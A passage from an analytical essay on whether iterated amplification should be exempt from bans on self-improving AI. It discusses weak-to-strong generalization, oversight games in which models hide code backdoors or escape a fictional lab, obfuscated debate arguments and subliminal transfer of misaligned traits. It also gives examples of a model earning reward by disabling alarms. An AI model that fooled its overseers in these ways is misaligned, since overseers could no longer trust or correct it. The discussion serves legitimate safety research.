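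| Player | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| Crazy Stone | About 1,900 |

The network alone was 2,130 Elo points below the full program. If the usual Elo formula holds over such a large gap, the network would win about one game in 200,000. But it was only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched ahead using 176 graphics chips, so it should win about three games in eight against that system without looking ahead. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) puts the network at roughly the level of a human professional.

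The 2,130 points probably overstate the gap between student and teacher, because the search had five seconds per move in the tournament but only about 0.4 seconds in the training games. The researchers rated the network alone only at the end, so they did not measure whether the ceiling condition held throughout. It very likely did, since they report that the search usually chose much stronger moves than the network alone.

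DeepMind also trained a network of the same design on the moves of human experts. It predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught player did, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours. A network that only imitates human games has a fixed level to aim for, whereas AlphaGo Zero's teacher became stronger whenever the network did.

### Ten rounds below the ceiling

A simple calculation shows how much a rising ceiling allows. Suppose that amplification multiplies a model's capability by 1.5 and that distillation keeps 90% of the result. Each round then multiplies capability by 1.5 × 0.9 = 1.35. If the starting model has a capability of 1, the rounds go like this:

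| Round | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 2.03 | 1.82 |
| 3 | 2.73 | 2.46 |
| 5 | 4.98 | 4.48 |
| 10 | 22.3 | 20.1 |

Each student is 10% less capable than its teacher, but the second student is more capable than the first teacher. After ten rounds, capability has grown about twentyfold.

If amplification multiplies capability by a and distillation keeps a fraction k of the result, n rounds multiply capability by (a × k)ⁿ. Capability grows as long as k is greater than 1/a. If a is 1.5, growth stops only when distillation keeps two thirds or less. Even if distillation is poor and keeps only 80%, capability grows about sixfold in ten rounds.

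In practice, a and k would change during training. According to Forethought, AlphaGo Zero stopped improving when its network could no longer get meaningfully better at predicting the search. On the Elo scale, where gains add instead of multiplying, the search was then adding about as much as distillation lost. Growth ended because these two effects balanced, even though the network was still far weaker than its teacher.

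Amplification can also fail. *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* (2026) applied the kind of search used in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, to language models on two sets of arithmetic problems. Accuracy fell when the models searched beyond a moderate amount. A modified search gave better answers with the extra computation, so the failure came from the search method, not a basic limit on language models.

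Measuring capability with a single number is also a simplification. Human beginners learn ladders, a capturing sequence, early, but AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in its training. Comparing a student with its teacher can be even harder. In *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*, Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on records of how specialised programs choose moves in board games. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6, although the programs that taught it cannot do mathematics at all. Whether the student is more capable than its teachers depends on the subject, so a regulator applying the ceiling condition would have to decide which subjects count.

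### One step and the whole sequence

The ceiling condition compares each student with its own teacher, so it limits one step, while the bans are meant to limit how far a sequence of models can go. Miotti worried that companies would use AI to get past every other limit on its development, and a loop could let them do this even if each student were slightly worse than its teacher.

AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games, or about 1,160 batches of 25,000. Silver and Hassabis write that the program improved by a small amount each time. An inspector who checked the ceiling condition after every batch might have found no violation, even though the program went from playing random moves to beating every earlier version of AlphaGo.

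The choice of comparison in the Beijing red line matters for the same reason. This growth would show up if each student were compared with the previous model, but might not if it were compared with the amplified system.

A cap on the improvement in each round would have much the same weakness as the ceiling condition. Under a 10% cap, models could still become more than ten times as capable after 25 rounds. Developers also choose how long a round lasts. DeepMind could have tested new versions every 500 steps instead of every 1,000, which would have roughly halved the improvement between tests without weakening the final program.

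A limit measured from a fixed starting point avoids this problem. If no student could be more than twice as capable as the original model, the loop in the worked example would have to stop after its second round, however the developer divided up the training. Such a limit could apply alongside the ceiling condition, which might still help with supervision because a system at least as capable as the student would be available to check it.

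### A game with a winner and no overseer

Christiano first posted *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* the day after DeepMind's announcement. He saw that the program resembled his own scheme, and called AlphaGo Zero a "nice proof-of-concept" for a promising alignment strategy. He proposed keeping the cycle but replacing the tree search with an amplification step that preserves alignment, such as letting a well-intentioned model think for longer or split a question into parts.

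He did not think that tree search would be safe outside games, even with a simple goal. A commenter explained that a search strong enough to maximise an imperfect measure will exploit its imperfections. For example, if planners scored bus routes by how many times people board a bus, a powerful search might choose routes that force everyone to change twice. Go doesn't have this problem because winning is exactly what the program is supposed to do.

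The winner of each game also gives the training a factual basis. In the same discussion, Charlie Steiner pointed out that someone wins a simulated game of Go even if both players move at random, so the network always has a real result to learn from. IDA has no such result. Another commenter replied that IDA has its own foundation, because at the bottom of the tree the overseer answers without consulting a model. That is true, but her answers are only as good as her judgment, which can be wrong, whereas the rules of Go define who won. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero is "better-grounded" and more likely to be stable than iterated amplification in general. He added that this had partly motivated some experiments, presumably OpenAI's puzzle trial.

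AlphaGo Zero is therefore good evidence that a loop can keep improving even though each student is weaker than its teacher, but it is not evidence that the students in IDA would remain aligned. It also doesn't fit any of the three versions of IDA. It was not an AI-run loop, because people chose the game, the method and the 55% rule, but no person or model of a person acted as overseer.

DeepMind used the cycle purely to gain capability, and the bans differ on whether they would allow that. *A Narrow Path* would explicitly forbid a language model that trains itself, and AlphaGo Zero, which learned from its own games, seems to break the same rule. The UK draft would probably allow AlphaGo Zero because people fixed its objective and method in advance. The ceiling condition doesn't affect either result.

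### The same cycle in language models

Deep Cogito cites AlphaGo as the pattern for its loop of long reasoning and distillation. Forethought says such a loop is arguably a form of "recursive self-improvement", but doubts whether it would work well. Progress might level off quickly, each new version might need many more parameters, or the rounds might take too long. If it did work, a company could make its best model much more capable before anyone outside the company knew.

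*Self-Improving Language Models with Bidirectional Evolutionary Search* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a more recent example. Its method amplifies a language model in two ways. The model combines pieces of different attempts at a problem, which can produce solutions it would rarely write in one go. It also splits the problem into smaller goals, each with its own check, to help the search identify promising unfinished attempts. The model then trains on the successful solutions.

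The researchers tested this on problems where ordinary training struggles because the model rarely finds a correct answer to learn from. On one set of multi-step reasoning questions, a standard reinforcement learning method lowered the accuracy of two small Llama models, one from 4.0% to 2.1% and the other from 6.6% to 5.6%. Training on solutions from the new search produced consistent gains on the tasks where standard methods failed.

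The model splits a problem into smaller goals, much as an overseer does in IDA, but the purpose here is to make the model more capable. During training, known answers supply the feedback that the winner of the game supplies in Go. When people use the search on mathematics or programming problems without known answers, the model writes its own check for the whole problem. If a developer also trained the model on solutions selected in that way, the training loop would have no overseer and no outside result like the winner of a Go game.

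## Experiments in which the trained model passes its overseer

AlphaGo Zero suggests that requiring the ceiling condition by law would do little to limit capability, but the requirement could still make sense if IDA were unsafe without it. Strictly speaking, the safety argument requires an overseer whom the student cannot fool, rather than the ceiling condition itself. Christiano hoped to get such an overseer by keeping it more capable than the student. This usually works, but a weaker student can sometimes fool a stronger overseer, and an overseer can sometimes be less capable than the student without being fooled.

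### Where the condition comes from

Both claims in Cotra's summary of the safety argument are about what the models try to do, not how capable they are. The ceiling condition comes from Christiano's explanation of how distillation could be safe. He has said he hopes the process will preserve alignment and keep the overseer smarter than the model she is training. Staying smarter is easy at first, because a person is smarter than an untrained model. Later she needs several copies of the model to stay ahead, and he expects her own contribution to be minimal by the end.

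When the student learns from rewards, the argument goes like this:

1. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score from the overseer.
2. If the overseer knows more than the student about what makes an answer good, the student cannot predict her mistakes. Its best way to score well is to give good answers.
3. If the student knows something about its answer that she doesn't, it may find an answer that looks good to her but is bad. Training then strengthens that behaviour.

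In Christiano's example, a model protects a computer network and earns a reward whenever nobody seems to have attacked it. If the model understands the network better than its overseer does, it could earn this reward by disabling the alarms.

A student trained by imitation has no score to exploit. A student that copies its teacher perfectly is exactly as capable as the teacher. If a student's answers are better than its teacher's, it must have learned to improve them from something other than imitation, such as its earlier training. This may be harmless, but the induction argument no longer applies, because it assumes the student behaves as its teacher would.

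In the 2018 design, the student started untrained. A developer today would probably start with a language model already trained on a huge amount of text. The overseer's helpers would normally be copies of a similar model, so she could get much of the same knowledge from them, but only if she asked the right questions.

### Capability and deception

Christiano recognised early on that a more capable overseer might not be enough. Suppose the overseer asks for an original picture and the student slightly alters an existing one. The student needs to know only that one picture, but the overseer might have to compare the student's work with every picture ever made to catch the copying.

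Arbital's *Informed oversight* gives a similar example in which a model earns a reward for filling in part of a Sudoku puzzle correctly. The overseer may be better at Sudoku in general, but she cannot tell whether a few digits belong to a full solution without working on that puzzle herself. The weaker model may have worked out parts of the puzzle that she has not.

An overseer can sometimes check the work of a much more capable student. If a student says that 8,051 is 83 times 97, anyone can check by multiplying. Even if the student were far better than its overseer at factoring numbers with hundreds of digits, the overseer could still catch a wrong answer the same way.

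| | Overseer can check the answer | Overseer can't check the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Student is less capable | An item's position after three shuffles | A copied picture presented as original |
| Student is more capable | The factors of a very large number | A network defence that disables the alarms |

The safety argument is doubtful in the right-hand column, whichever system is more capable. The ceiling condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient, although a more capable overseer can usually check more. Christiano wanted the overseer to be more capable in a stronger sense, with all the information the student has about its answer. Showing the overseer how the student produced the answer can help. This is fairly easy if the student looked up a picture and copied it, but much harder if it memorised the picture during training.

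Another researcher asked Christiano why the overseer couldn't give a low score to anything she didn't understand. The student would be no better than its overseer, but the next amplification would raise that limit. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer who rejected them would get a less useful model than a competitor who rewarded whatever worked. By the time she understood them, the model might be capable of more complicated ones. If she instead accepted actions because similar ones had worked before, a student could again earn rewards by disabling the alarms.

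He objects to the cautious approach mostly because of competition. A law that held every developer to the same standard would weaken that objection, since careful developers would lose less business to careless ones. The models would still be less useful than they could be, but supporters of a ban already accept that.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

OpenAI tested what happens when the ceiling condition fails. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used small language models to supervise larger ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI smarter than themselves. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and pretraining the largest took about ten million times as much computation as pretraining the smallest.

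For each task, the researchers trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions, mistakes included. They then trained a large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with good supervision. Their main measure was the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (large model trained on correct answers − supervisor)

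If the supervisor gets 60% of questions right, the student gets 70%, and the large model trained on correct answers gets 80%, the student has recovered half the gap. A student no better than its supervisor recovers none of it, so any positive result means the student has violated the ceiling condition on that task.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the researchers' improvements |
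|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often over 50% for the largest students | From about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Close to zero with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes over 40% when the two models were close in size | Clear gains from using medium-sized models as intermediate supervisors |
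| Predicting which chatbot answer people prefer | Usually about 10%, and almost never over 20% | A further 10 to 20 percentage points from extra training on the text of the conversations |

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every pairing. The weakest results came from predicting people's preferences, the task closest to oversight because a model that does this is a reward model. The researchers measured only the accuracy of these reward models and did not use them to train a chatbot, so the experiments cannot show whether a student would have learned to exploit a weak supervisor's mistakes.

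The chess improvement came from a process that partly resembles a series of IDA rounds. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which supervised a still larger one, for three training steps in all. The same process helped much less on the language questions and not at all with reward models. It differs from IDA in that each supervisor worked alone. IDA is meant to make the teacher more capable than the student before training begins, whereas this process relied on each student surpassing its teacher.

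### How a student beats the system it copies

Suppose a supervisor answers 70 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A student that always agrees with it will also get 70. To get 80, the student must be right in ten more of its disagreements with the supervisor than it is wrong. Burns and colleagues similarly note that, with unlimited data, a student that simply fitted the supervisor's labels would copy the supervisor perfectly and, by their own measure, recover none of the gap.

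When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as it learned to copy the supervisor's mistakes. On the language questions, stopping training at the best point would have recovered about 15 more percentage points of the gap, but finding that point required the correct answers. Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The method that recovered nearly 80% of the gap strengthened the student's confidence in its own predictions, even when the supervisor disagreed.

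*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) formalizes part of this account. It proves that, for one type of prediction problem and under certain assumptions, the student can outperform its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree. It finds that the teacher needs to perform well on new questions and have a realistic level of confidence, and that too much training makes the student copy its teacher's faults.

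These results support the view that a student surpasses its teacher by doing something other than imitation. They also reveal a difficulty for safety, because the student's disagreement helps only when the teacher is wrong, and an overseer who doesn't know the right answer cannot tell whether the student has corrected her or departed from what she wants. OpenAI's researchers could tell because they had the correct answers, but IDA is meant for tasks where nobody has them.

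### The case for letting students go further

Burns and colleagues thought a student could safely surpass its supervisor if it learned what the supervisor was trying to teach. In their view, the supervisor only needs to draw out what a strong model already knows, not give it new abilities. A model that can write complicated code probably also has some idea of whether the code does what the user asked. A supervisor's imperfect examples might be enough to teach it to report this honestly.

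If a student can learn its overseer's intentions instead of copying her judgments, mistakes included, then keeping it at or below her level could make it less safe, because it could otherwise spot dangerous code that she would have missed. The researchers hoped that developers could eventually train reward models and safety checkers this way and use them to align even stronger systems.

One of their tests gives this idea some support. They trained a very simple classifier to read the correct answers from a large model's internal activity, and it was right 72% of the time. After the large model had trained on a weak supervisor's labels, the same kind of classifier reached 78%. Training the whole model on correct answers gave 82%. Training on the flawed labels evidently made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though the model also copied some of the supervisor's mistakes.

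The researchers also gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. First, their large models had not learned to imitate small models before the experiment, but future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say. Such a model could learn to give its overseer's answer instead of the one it has reason to think is true. Second, the large models had probably already been trained on material much like the test questions. Future models may have abilities that no person has ever demonstrated in writing, and a weak supervisor could find these harder to draw out. A small trial with image models was encouraging on the second point, since students surpassed their supervisor even though their earlier training included no image labels.

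A more basic problem is that accuracy is weak evidence about goals. A model that wants to help its overseer and a model that wants her approval would give the same answers wherever she can check them and differ only where she can't, which are the cases that matter for the safety argument. OpenAI's students had no apparent reason to mislead anyone, so the experiments show that surpassing a supervisor is common and can be harmless, but not that it would be harmless in a model with aims of its own. Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real products.

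They also saw their approach as an addition to scalable oversight. A developer could use amplification to improve the overseer's judgments and rely on generalisation for whatever she still got wrong. EnsemW2S is a step towards this, combining several weak models into one supervisor. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) combines methods for making AI systems act cautiously with statistical methods that have formal guarantees, and applies them after training, while the system is in use. Such safeguards could help if a student turned out to be more capable than its overseer, but they don't repair the induction argument, which is about what each student learns in training.

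### Oversight as the gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested models that were trying to defeat their overseers. They had language models, including GPT-4o, play games in which one side tries to get away with something and the other tries to stop it. Each model received two Elo ratings per game, one as attacker and one as overseer. The overseer's chance of winning is

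1 / (1 + 10^((attacker's rating − overseer's rating)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as the attacker wins half the time. One rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time, and one rated 400 points higher wins about 91%.

The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, using its score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model is able to play at all, rise in a straight line as general ability increases, and level off once the model plays perfectly. They used the fitted lines to predict how often oversight would succeed against an attacker 400 points above the overseer in general ability:

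| Game | What the attacker tries to do | Which side gains more from general ability | Predicted success of oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Persuade a judge to accept its assigned side | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Hide among five villagers while eliminating them | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hide a fault in a program | Attacker | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Escape from a fictional AI company | Overseer | 9.4% |

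The figure for Debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. The predictions generally get worse as the gap widens.

These percentages are forecasts, and some extrapolate well beyond the games' results. In Backdoor Code, even the strongest attackers did not do much better than 50% against the weakest overseers. Smarter attackers did better mainly because more of their faults worked, not because they hid them better. The attackers were also following instructions to deceive, and role-playing an escape is very different from actually escaping. The games are therefore weak evidence about how large a gap between the two sides would be dangerous, though they are good evidence that the gap matters.

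The predictions already assume that developers use the best number of steps. Engels and colleagues studied a chain in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Every step has to succeed. Whether smaller steps help depends on how much the task favours the overseer when both sides have the same general ability. In the simplest version of the researchers' model, where both sides gain game skill at the same rate as general ability, two cases with the same odds in a single step turn out very differently:

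| Number of steps | Overseer's advantage is 200 points, total gap is 500 | Overseer's advantage is 700 points, total gap is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 2 | 18% | 58% |
| 4 | 14% | 75% |
| 6 | 8% | 76% |

In the first case, each extra step makes the individual contests easier but adds another chance to fail, and the added risk soon outweighs the benefit. In the second, the overseer is so strong in her role that six small steps work much better than one large one.

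IDA adds amplification to this chain so that the overseer is stronger than the student in every round. Engels and colleagues treat oversight as unnecessary when a trusted overseer is stronger than the system it oversees. That makes sense if the overseer can do the work itself. In IDA, however, the amplified system is too slow for everyday use, so developers still need to know that the student is safe.

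By the Elo formula, the ceiling condition also seems too weak as a safety test, because any lead satisfies it, however small. An overseer 200 points ahead of her student would usually win a single round, but would win ten in a row only about 6% of the time. To have a 95% chance of winning fifty rounds in a row, she would need a lead of about 1,200 points in every round. These figures treat every round as an independent contest with a student that is trying to deceive her. That is harsher than IDA's supporters expect, since the students won't try to deceive her if distillation preserves alignment.

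Even a large lead by the overseer is hard to verify, because a student's abilities can be uneven. The fitted lines differed so much between games that a student could be well below its overseer in general ability and still be above her in the one skill it would need in order to mislead her.

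## The dispute between Yudkowsky and Christiano over safety across rounds

A student that remains less capable than its overseer can still be dangerous, because if the amplified system pursues something harmful, a slightly weaker copy of it will pursue it too, only less effectively. Justifying an exemption for IDA would therefore require some other reason to believe that the models stay safe over many rounds.

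Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, doubted that safety would hold across rounds. In *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* (2018), he argued that safe parts may not make a safe whole, that exact imitation of people may be unattainable, and that small errors in imitation may not stay small. In replies added to the text, Christiano accepted these as real difficulties but thought Yudkowsky overestimated how hard they would be to solve.

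### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

Yudkowsky uses the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room to object to amplification. A person who speaks only English sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese characters. To people outside, the room seems to understand Chinese, but the person inside doesn't, so he couldn't use the room to order the food he likes. Similarly, the good intentions of people in a large tree of questions may not affect its answers if none of them understands what the tree is doing.

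Yudkowsky's test case was Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that relies on advanced calculus. The workers in his example start the day knowing only arithmetic, can learn algebra by evening, and then stop work for good. He could not see how any number of them could invent the method, except by carrying out the steps of a program none of them understood. The program would then be doing the thinking, and nothing would make it share the workers' values.

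Christiano replied that his argument does not assume that good parts always make a good whole. In his view, a system becomes misaligned when some process inside it searches for ways to achieve the wrong goal. He wants to start with weak models that contain no such process, combine them without introducing one, and repeat. He conceded that well-meaning agents could still carry out a harmful search together, in which case "we're back to square one".

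He thought the real disagreement was about how far people can split up intellectual work, and hoped that experiments would settle it. In the comments on the post, someone asked a sceptic whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, really could not match one scientist working for a year. They probably could on many problems, but that would only show that the tree is capable. A harmful plan spread across thousands of those weeks might still look innocent to every scientist who worked on it.

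### Imperfect copies

Yudkowsky did find one part of IDA exciting, the idea of exactly imitating a trustworthy person. An exact imitation would have no hidden properties that the person lacked. Ordinary training can reward a program for solving a Rubik's Cube, because anyone can check that it does, but it is much harder to check that the program does nothing else, such as using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

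However, imitating someone exactly can be harder than outperforming them. Yudkowsky argues that it is easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose games a scholar could not tell from his. A perfect imitator of people might therefore have to be smarter than they are. In that case, before IDA could begin, developers would need a very powerful AI that they had no reason to trust.

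If developers settle for imperfect imitation, the kind of error matters. Yudkowsky would mostly trust a model that behaved exactly like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but not one that merely seemed human in conversation, even though both could satisfy the ceiling condition. The second model could have any flaw that people fail to notice.

Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and said he did not rely on it. His students could make plenty of mistakes, as long as being less capable did not also make them less well-intentioned. To ensure this, he wanted an overseer who was smarter than the student and could see how it reached its answers, along with training that prevented catastrophic failures. If either proved impossible, he would be "largely convinced that I'm doomed".

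Christiano had once considered a different safeguard, which was to train a million models to predict what a person would do and discard any that made bad predictions. Yudkowsky estimated that exposing a model that cheated only rarely would take about 14 million samples, each a full day of somebody's thinking, or roughly 60,000 years of full-time work in total. Christiano thought better mathematics could reduce the number enormously, but he had become pessimistic about the approach for other reasons.

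### How failures multiply

If the rounds are independent and each has a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that safety is preserved throughout is about 90% after ten rounds and about 60% after fifty. At 95% per round, it falls to about 60% after ten rounds. A 99% chance of preserving safety through ten rounds would require about 99.9% per round.

Failures also multiply within a round, as mistakes did in the shuffle puzzle. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, gives the example of a model that misbehaves 1% of the time. If one failure is enough to spoil the result, a combination of ten of its decisions fails 9.6% of the time. A student that copies this system faithfully also copies its failure rate, and the next amplification multiplies it again. If each round combines ten decisions, a model that starts with a failure rate of one in a million reaches 63% after six rounds and almost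 100% after seven.

Christiano's remedy, which he proposed in 2016, is called reliability amplification. Three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and each votes for all the answers it approves of. The system then picks one of the answers with the most votes. A single bad copy should lose to the two good ones, so the vote fails only if at least two copies are bad. In the ideal case, the numbers look like this:

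| Failure rate of one copy | Ten decisions by single copies | Ten decisions by votes of three |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 0.3% |
| 3.5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 65% | 25% |

A model that starts with a 1% error rate ends the round more reliable, so the rounds can continue. A model that starts above about 3.5% gets worse each round, even with the voting.

The table assumes that copies fail independently, but copies of one student share its faults and may all approve the same bad answer, so developers would probably have to train several students separately. The table also assumes that good copies can recognise good answers. Christiano pointed out that if a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and the copies can't agree on which are good, voting may never reduce the failure rate below 1%. A malicious copy that was much smarter than the others could also win them over. Copies that spend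 time arguing have less time for the question, so voting reduces capability somewhat. The scheme works only if amplification adds more capability than voting removes.

### Why Christiano rejects independence

Multiplying the rounds together assumes that a small error stays in the system forever. Christiano thinks later rounds can repair the error because a corrigible AI, meaning one disposed to accept correction, helps people find its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control (*Corrigibility*, 2017).

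Suppose a helper overestimates how much the overseer cares about direct bus routes. An ordinary agent would prefer a successor that shares its own preferences, so the mistake would persist. A corrigible agent would instead prefer one that shares the overseer's. It knows she would want any misunderstanding corrected, even if it doesn't know what the misunderstanding is. Christiano compares this to walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small stumble does little harm, rather than along a balance beam.

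Suppose, as a toy example, that each round adds one unit of drift away from what the overseer wants. Without correction, the drift is 10 units after ten rounds and 50 after fifty. If each round also removes half of the drift it inherits, the total never reaches 2. Correction would still fail if one round introduced an error so large that the model stopped being corrigible. Christiano therefore worries about separate, serious failures rather than slight deviations.

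Different rounds may fail from the same cause, which is another reason to doubt that their risks are independent. If the only risk is that corrigibility might be impossible to train, then a 95% chance that one round is safe means about a 95% chance that all ten are. But if it is impossible, all ten rounds fail, and voting among the copies doesn't help.

Christiano's claim also does not cover catastrophic mistakes. *My Understanding of Paul Christiano's Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* (2020) includes a comment he made on a draft, in which he says that IDA is meant to prevent only intentional catastrophes. By that explainer's definition, an AI that accidentally knocks down a house while trying to paint a wall in its owner's favourite colour is aligned, though a regulator would presumably want to prevent such accidents too.

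Yudkowsky doubts that the ravine exists for very capable systems. He compares teaching an AI to defer to people with teaching it that 51 is a prime number. A simple system might hold that belief, but a more capable one would keep finding facts that contradict it, such as 51 = 3 × 17, and would have to stop itself from learning the truth. He also points out that evolution selected humans only for passing on their genes, yet humans ended up with hundreds of other goals.

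Christiano answered that evolution involved no effort to prevent this, whereas developers can test a model in situations where the right goal and a wrong one lead to different behaviour, and can use an overseer almost as smart as the model. He thinks training for corrigibility resembles breeding animals for docility, which is easier than breeding them to care about one precise thing. In *Corrigibility*, he adds that even a fairly weak model can predict that people do not want to be misled, and that smarter models will predict this better. That is probably true, but a model could predict perfectly what its overseer wants without being motivated to provide it.

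Later critics have questioned whether the correction happens by itself. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* describes the idea as an abstract description of ordinary engineering, in which people test a system, understand what is wrong and design a fix. In this account, corrigibility matters because a model without it would have reasons to interfere with this process. If so, the repairs depend on people finding the faults. Another critic notes that a change in a model could weaken both its self-monitoring and its desire for correction. In the toy calculation, each round would then remove a smaller share of the drift as the drift grew.

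There is very little evidence for either side. Max Harms, who wants developers to make corrigibility an AI's only goal, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that his proposal had led to essentially no empirical work, such as benchmarks or training runs. Christiano's version of corrigibility differs from Harms's, but it is also supported mainly by argument.

### Training against the worst case

A model can look corrigible throughout training and still fail badly on an unusual input. Christiano acknowledges that learned corrigibility does not protect against this. In 2018 he called the difficulty of controlling worst-case behavior one of the most likely reasons that aligning systems like today's might be impossible.

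Christiano's main suggestion is adversarial training, in which an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail and developers train the model on those inputs. The adversary never finds every failure. He imagines that the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds to discover. The 25th would then take about a year and the 30th about 34 years, while a model in wide use could fail in these ways much sooner.

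*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) tested adversarial training on a narrow task. The researchers trained a filter to reject story continuations in which somebody gets hurt, while people searched for injuries that it missed. Adversarial training doubled the time people needed to find one with a special tool, from 13 to 26 minutes. This is progress, but it is far from a guarantee of safety, because people could still beat the filter within half an hour.

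Christiano also hopes for mathematical proofs that a model never behaves catastrophically, and for tools that reveal what it is computing. A proof requires a precise definition of catastrophe, which nobody has. These tools could expose a hidden fault, but he warns against simply training that fault away, because repeated training might remove only the faults that people can see. He would treat such a discovery as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

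### Flaws that no single step reveals

Two years after the exchange, Christiano helped uncover a problem that supports part of Yudkowsky's case. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments on debate, a method in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person judges. Like IDA, debate splits a large question into parts that a person can assess. In these experiments, people played the debaters and argued about physics problems.

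The experiments showed that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. The researchers' simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. Mathematicians know that it has prime factors but have not found them. A dishonest debater who wants to deny this can choose a number X and make two claims, that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and that it has none above X. At least one claim is false, but an honest opponent can't say which without solving a problem that nobody has solved.

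The dishonest debater can repeat this trick at every level, until one false step is hidden among many true ones. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, a judge who checks ten steps at random has a 1% chance of finding the flaw. A sound argument of the same length looks almost identical to her. Barnes and Christiano doubted that the RSA example would fool anyone, because the opponent could explain why factoring is unusually hard. But as far as they could tell, such obfuscated arguments were possible for every physics question they had been studying.

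An overseer in IDA could face the same difficulty when she combines her helpers' answers, since each may look right while the conclusion is wrong. A student trained on her approval might learn to produce such answers without knowing where the flaw is. The ceiling condition would not prevent this, because the student would not need to be smarter than she is. Barnes and Christiano said the problem might be an important limitation for both IDA and debate. They concluded that people might have to trust only arguments that are small or that remain valid despite a few errors, and believed that many important decisions have no such argument.

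*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains part of the reason. An AI may reach a conclusion quickly in terms that only another AI can follow, while a version that a person could check is too long for any AI to write out. Splitting the short version into parts is supposed to let a person check it anyway, but obfuscated arguments arise during that splitting.

In 2025, debate researchers proposed a partial solution called prover-estimator debate. One AI, the prover, splits its claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives each smaller claim a probability, which the prover may challenge as too high or too low. In the RSA example, the estimator could give both claims a probability of 50%. The estimator no longer has to find the false claim, and a prover that doesn't know which claim is false can't show that either estimate is wrong.

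The researchers proved that, under certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without much more computation than a dishonest one. The main assumption is that the conclusion does not depend on tiny changes in the probabilities, which excludes arguments that fail if a single step is slightly doubtful. One commenter praised the mathematics but did not think it was a substantial reason to change one's mind about whether obfuscated arguments threaten methods that split problems into parts. Another participant argued that models already apply much of what they learn on checkable questions to vaguer ones, so the practical value of debate depends on how efficiently it can make them more reliable. Because the proof is about debate, a developer would have to adapt the procedure before it could help an IDA overseer.

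### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Even a perfect check of every answer might miss what a student learns from its teacher. In *Subliminal Learning*, published in July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then had it continue lists of numbers. A program discarded any reply that wasn't just numbers in the right format. The researchers trained a fresh copy of the original model on 10,000 of the remaining replies. When they asked this student for its favourite animal, it chose the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before training.

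Harmful traits spread in the same way. The researchers trained another teacher to write insecure code, which also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666, from its output. Its student still gave misaligned answers to nearly 10% of open-ended questions, compared with none for the original model and under 1% for students of ordinary teachers. The researchers searched the data by hand and with other AI models but did not find the traits.

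The effect depends on the student and teacher starting from the same or nearly the same model. A model from a different family did not reliably pick up GPT-4.1 nano's preferences when trained on numbers it generated. Cloud and colleagues also proved a limited version of the result. If a student and its teacher start with the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on the teacher's output, whatever the subject, cannot move the student away from the teacher and generally moves it closer.

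IDA would usually meet this condition, since developers would probably build each student from the previous one. In a human-modelled loop, a fault in the helpers could reach the student even through correct answers about bus routes. The risk is probably lower in a human-run loop if the overseer writes the final answers in her own words.

The researchers deliberately gave the teachers their harmful traits, so the experiments don't show that IDA creates such traits. The same mechanism might also support Christiano's position, since a corrigible teacher could pass on its corrigibility without anyone designing the transfer. Starting each student from an unrelated model would probably block both effects, but the developer would have to pay to pretrain a new model each time. If she keeps the shared starting point, she can't tell from the training answers alone which traits the student will inherit,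 and would have to examine both the teacher and the student.

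## What an exemption would have to require

Whether IDA needs an exemption depends on what a rule tests, and the proposals test different things:

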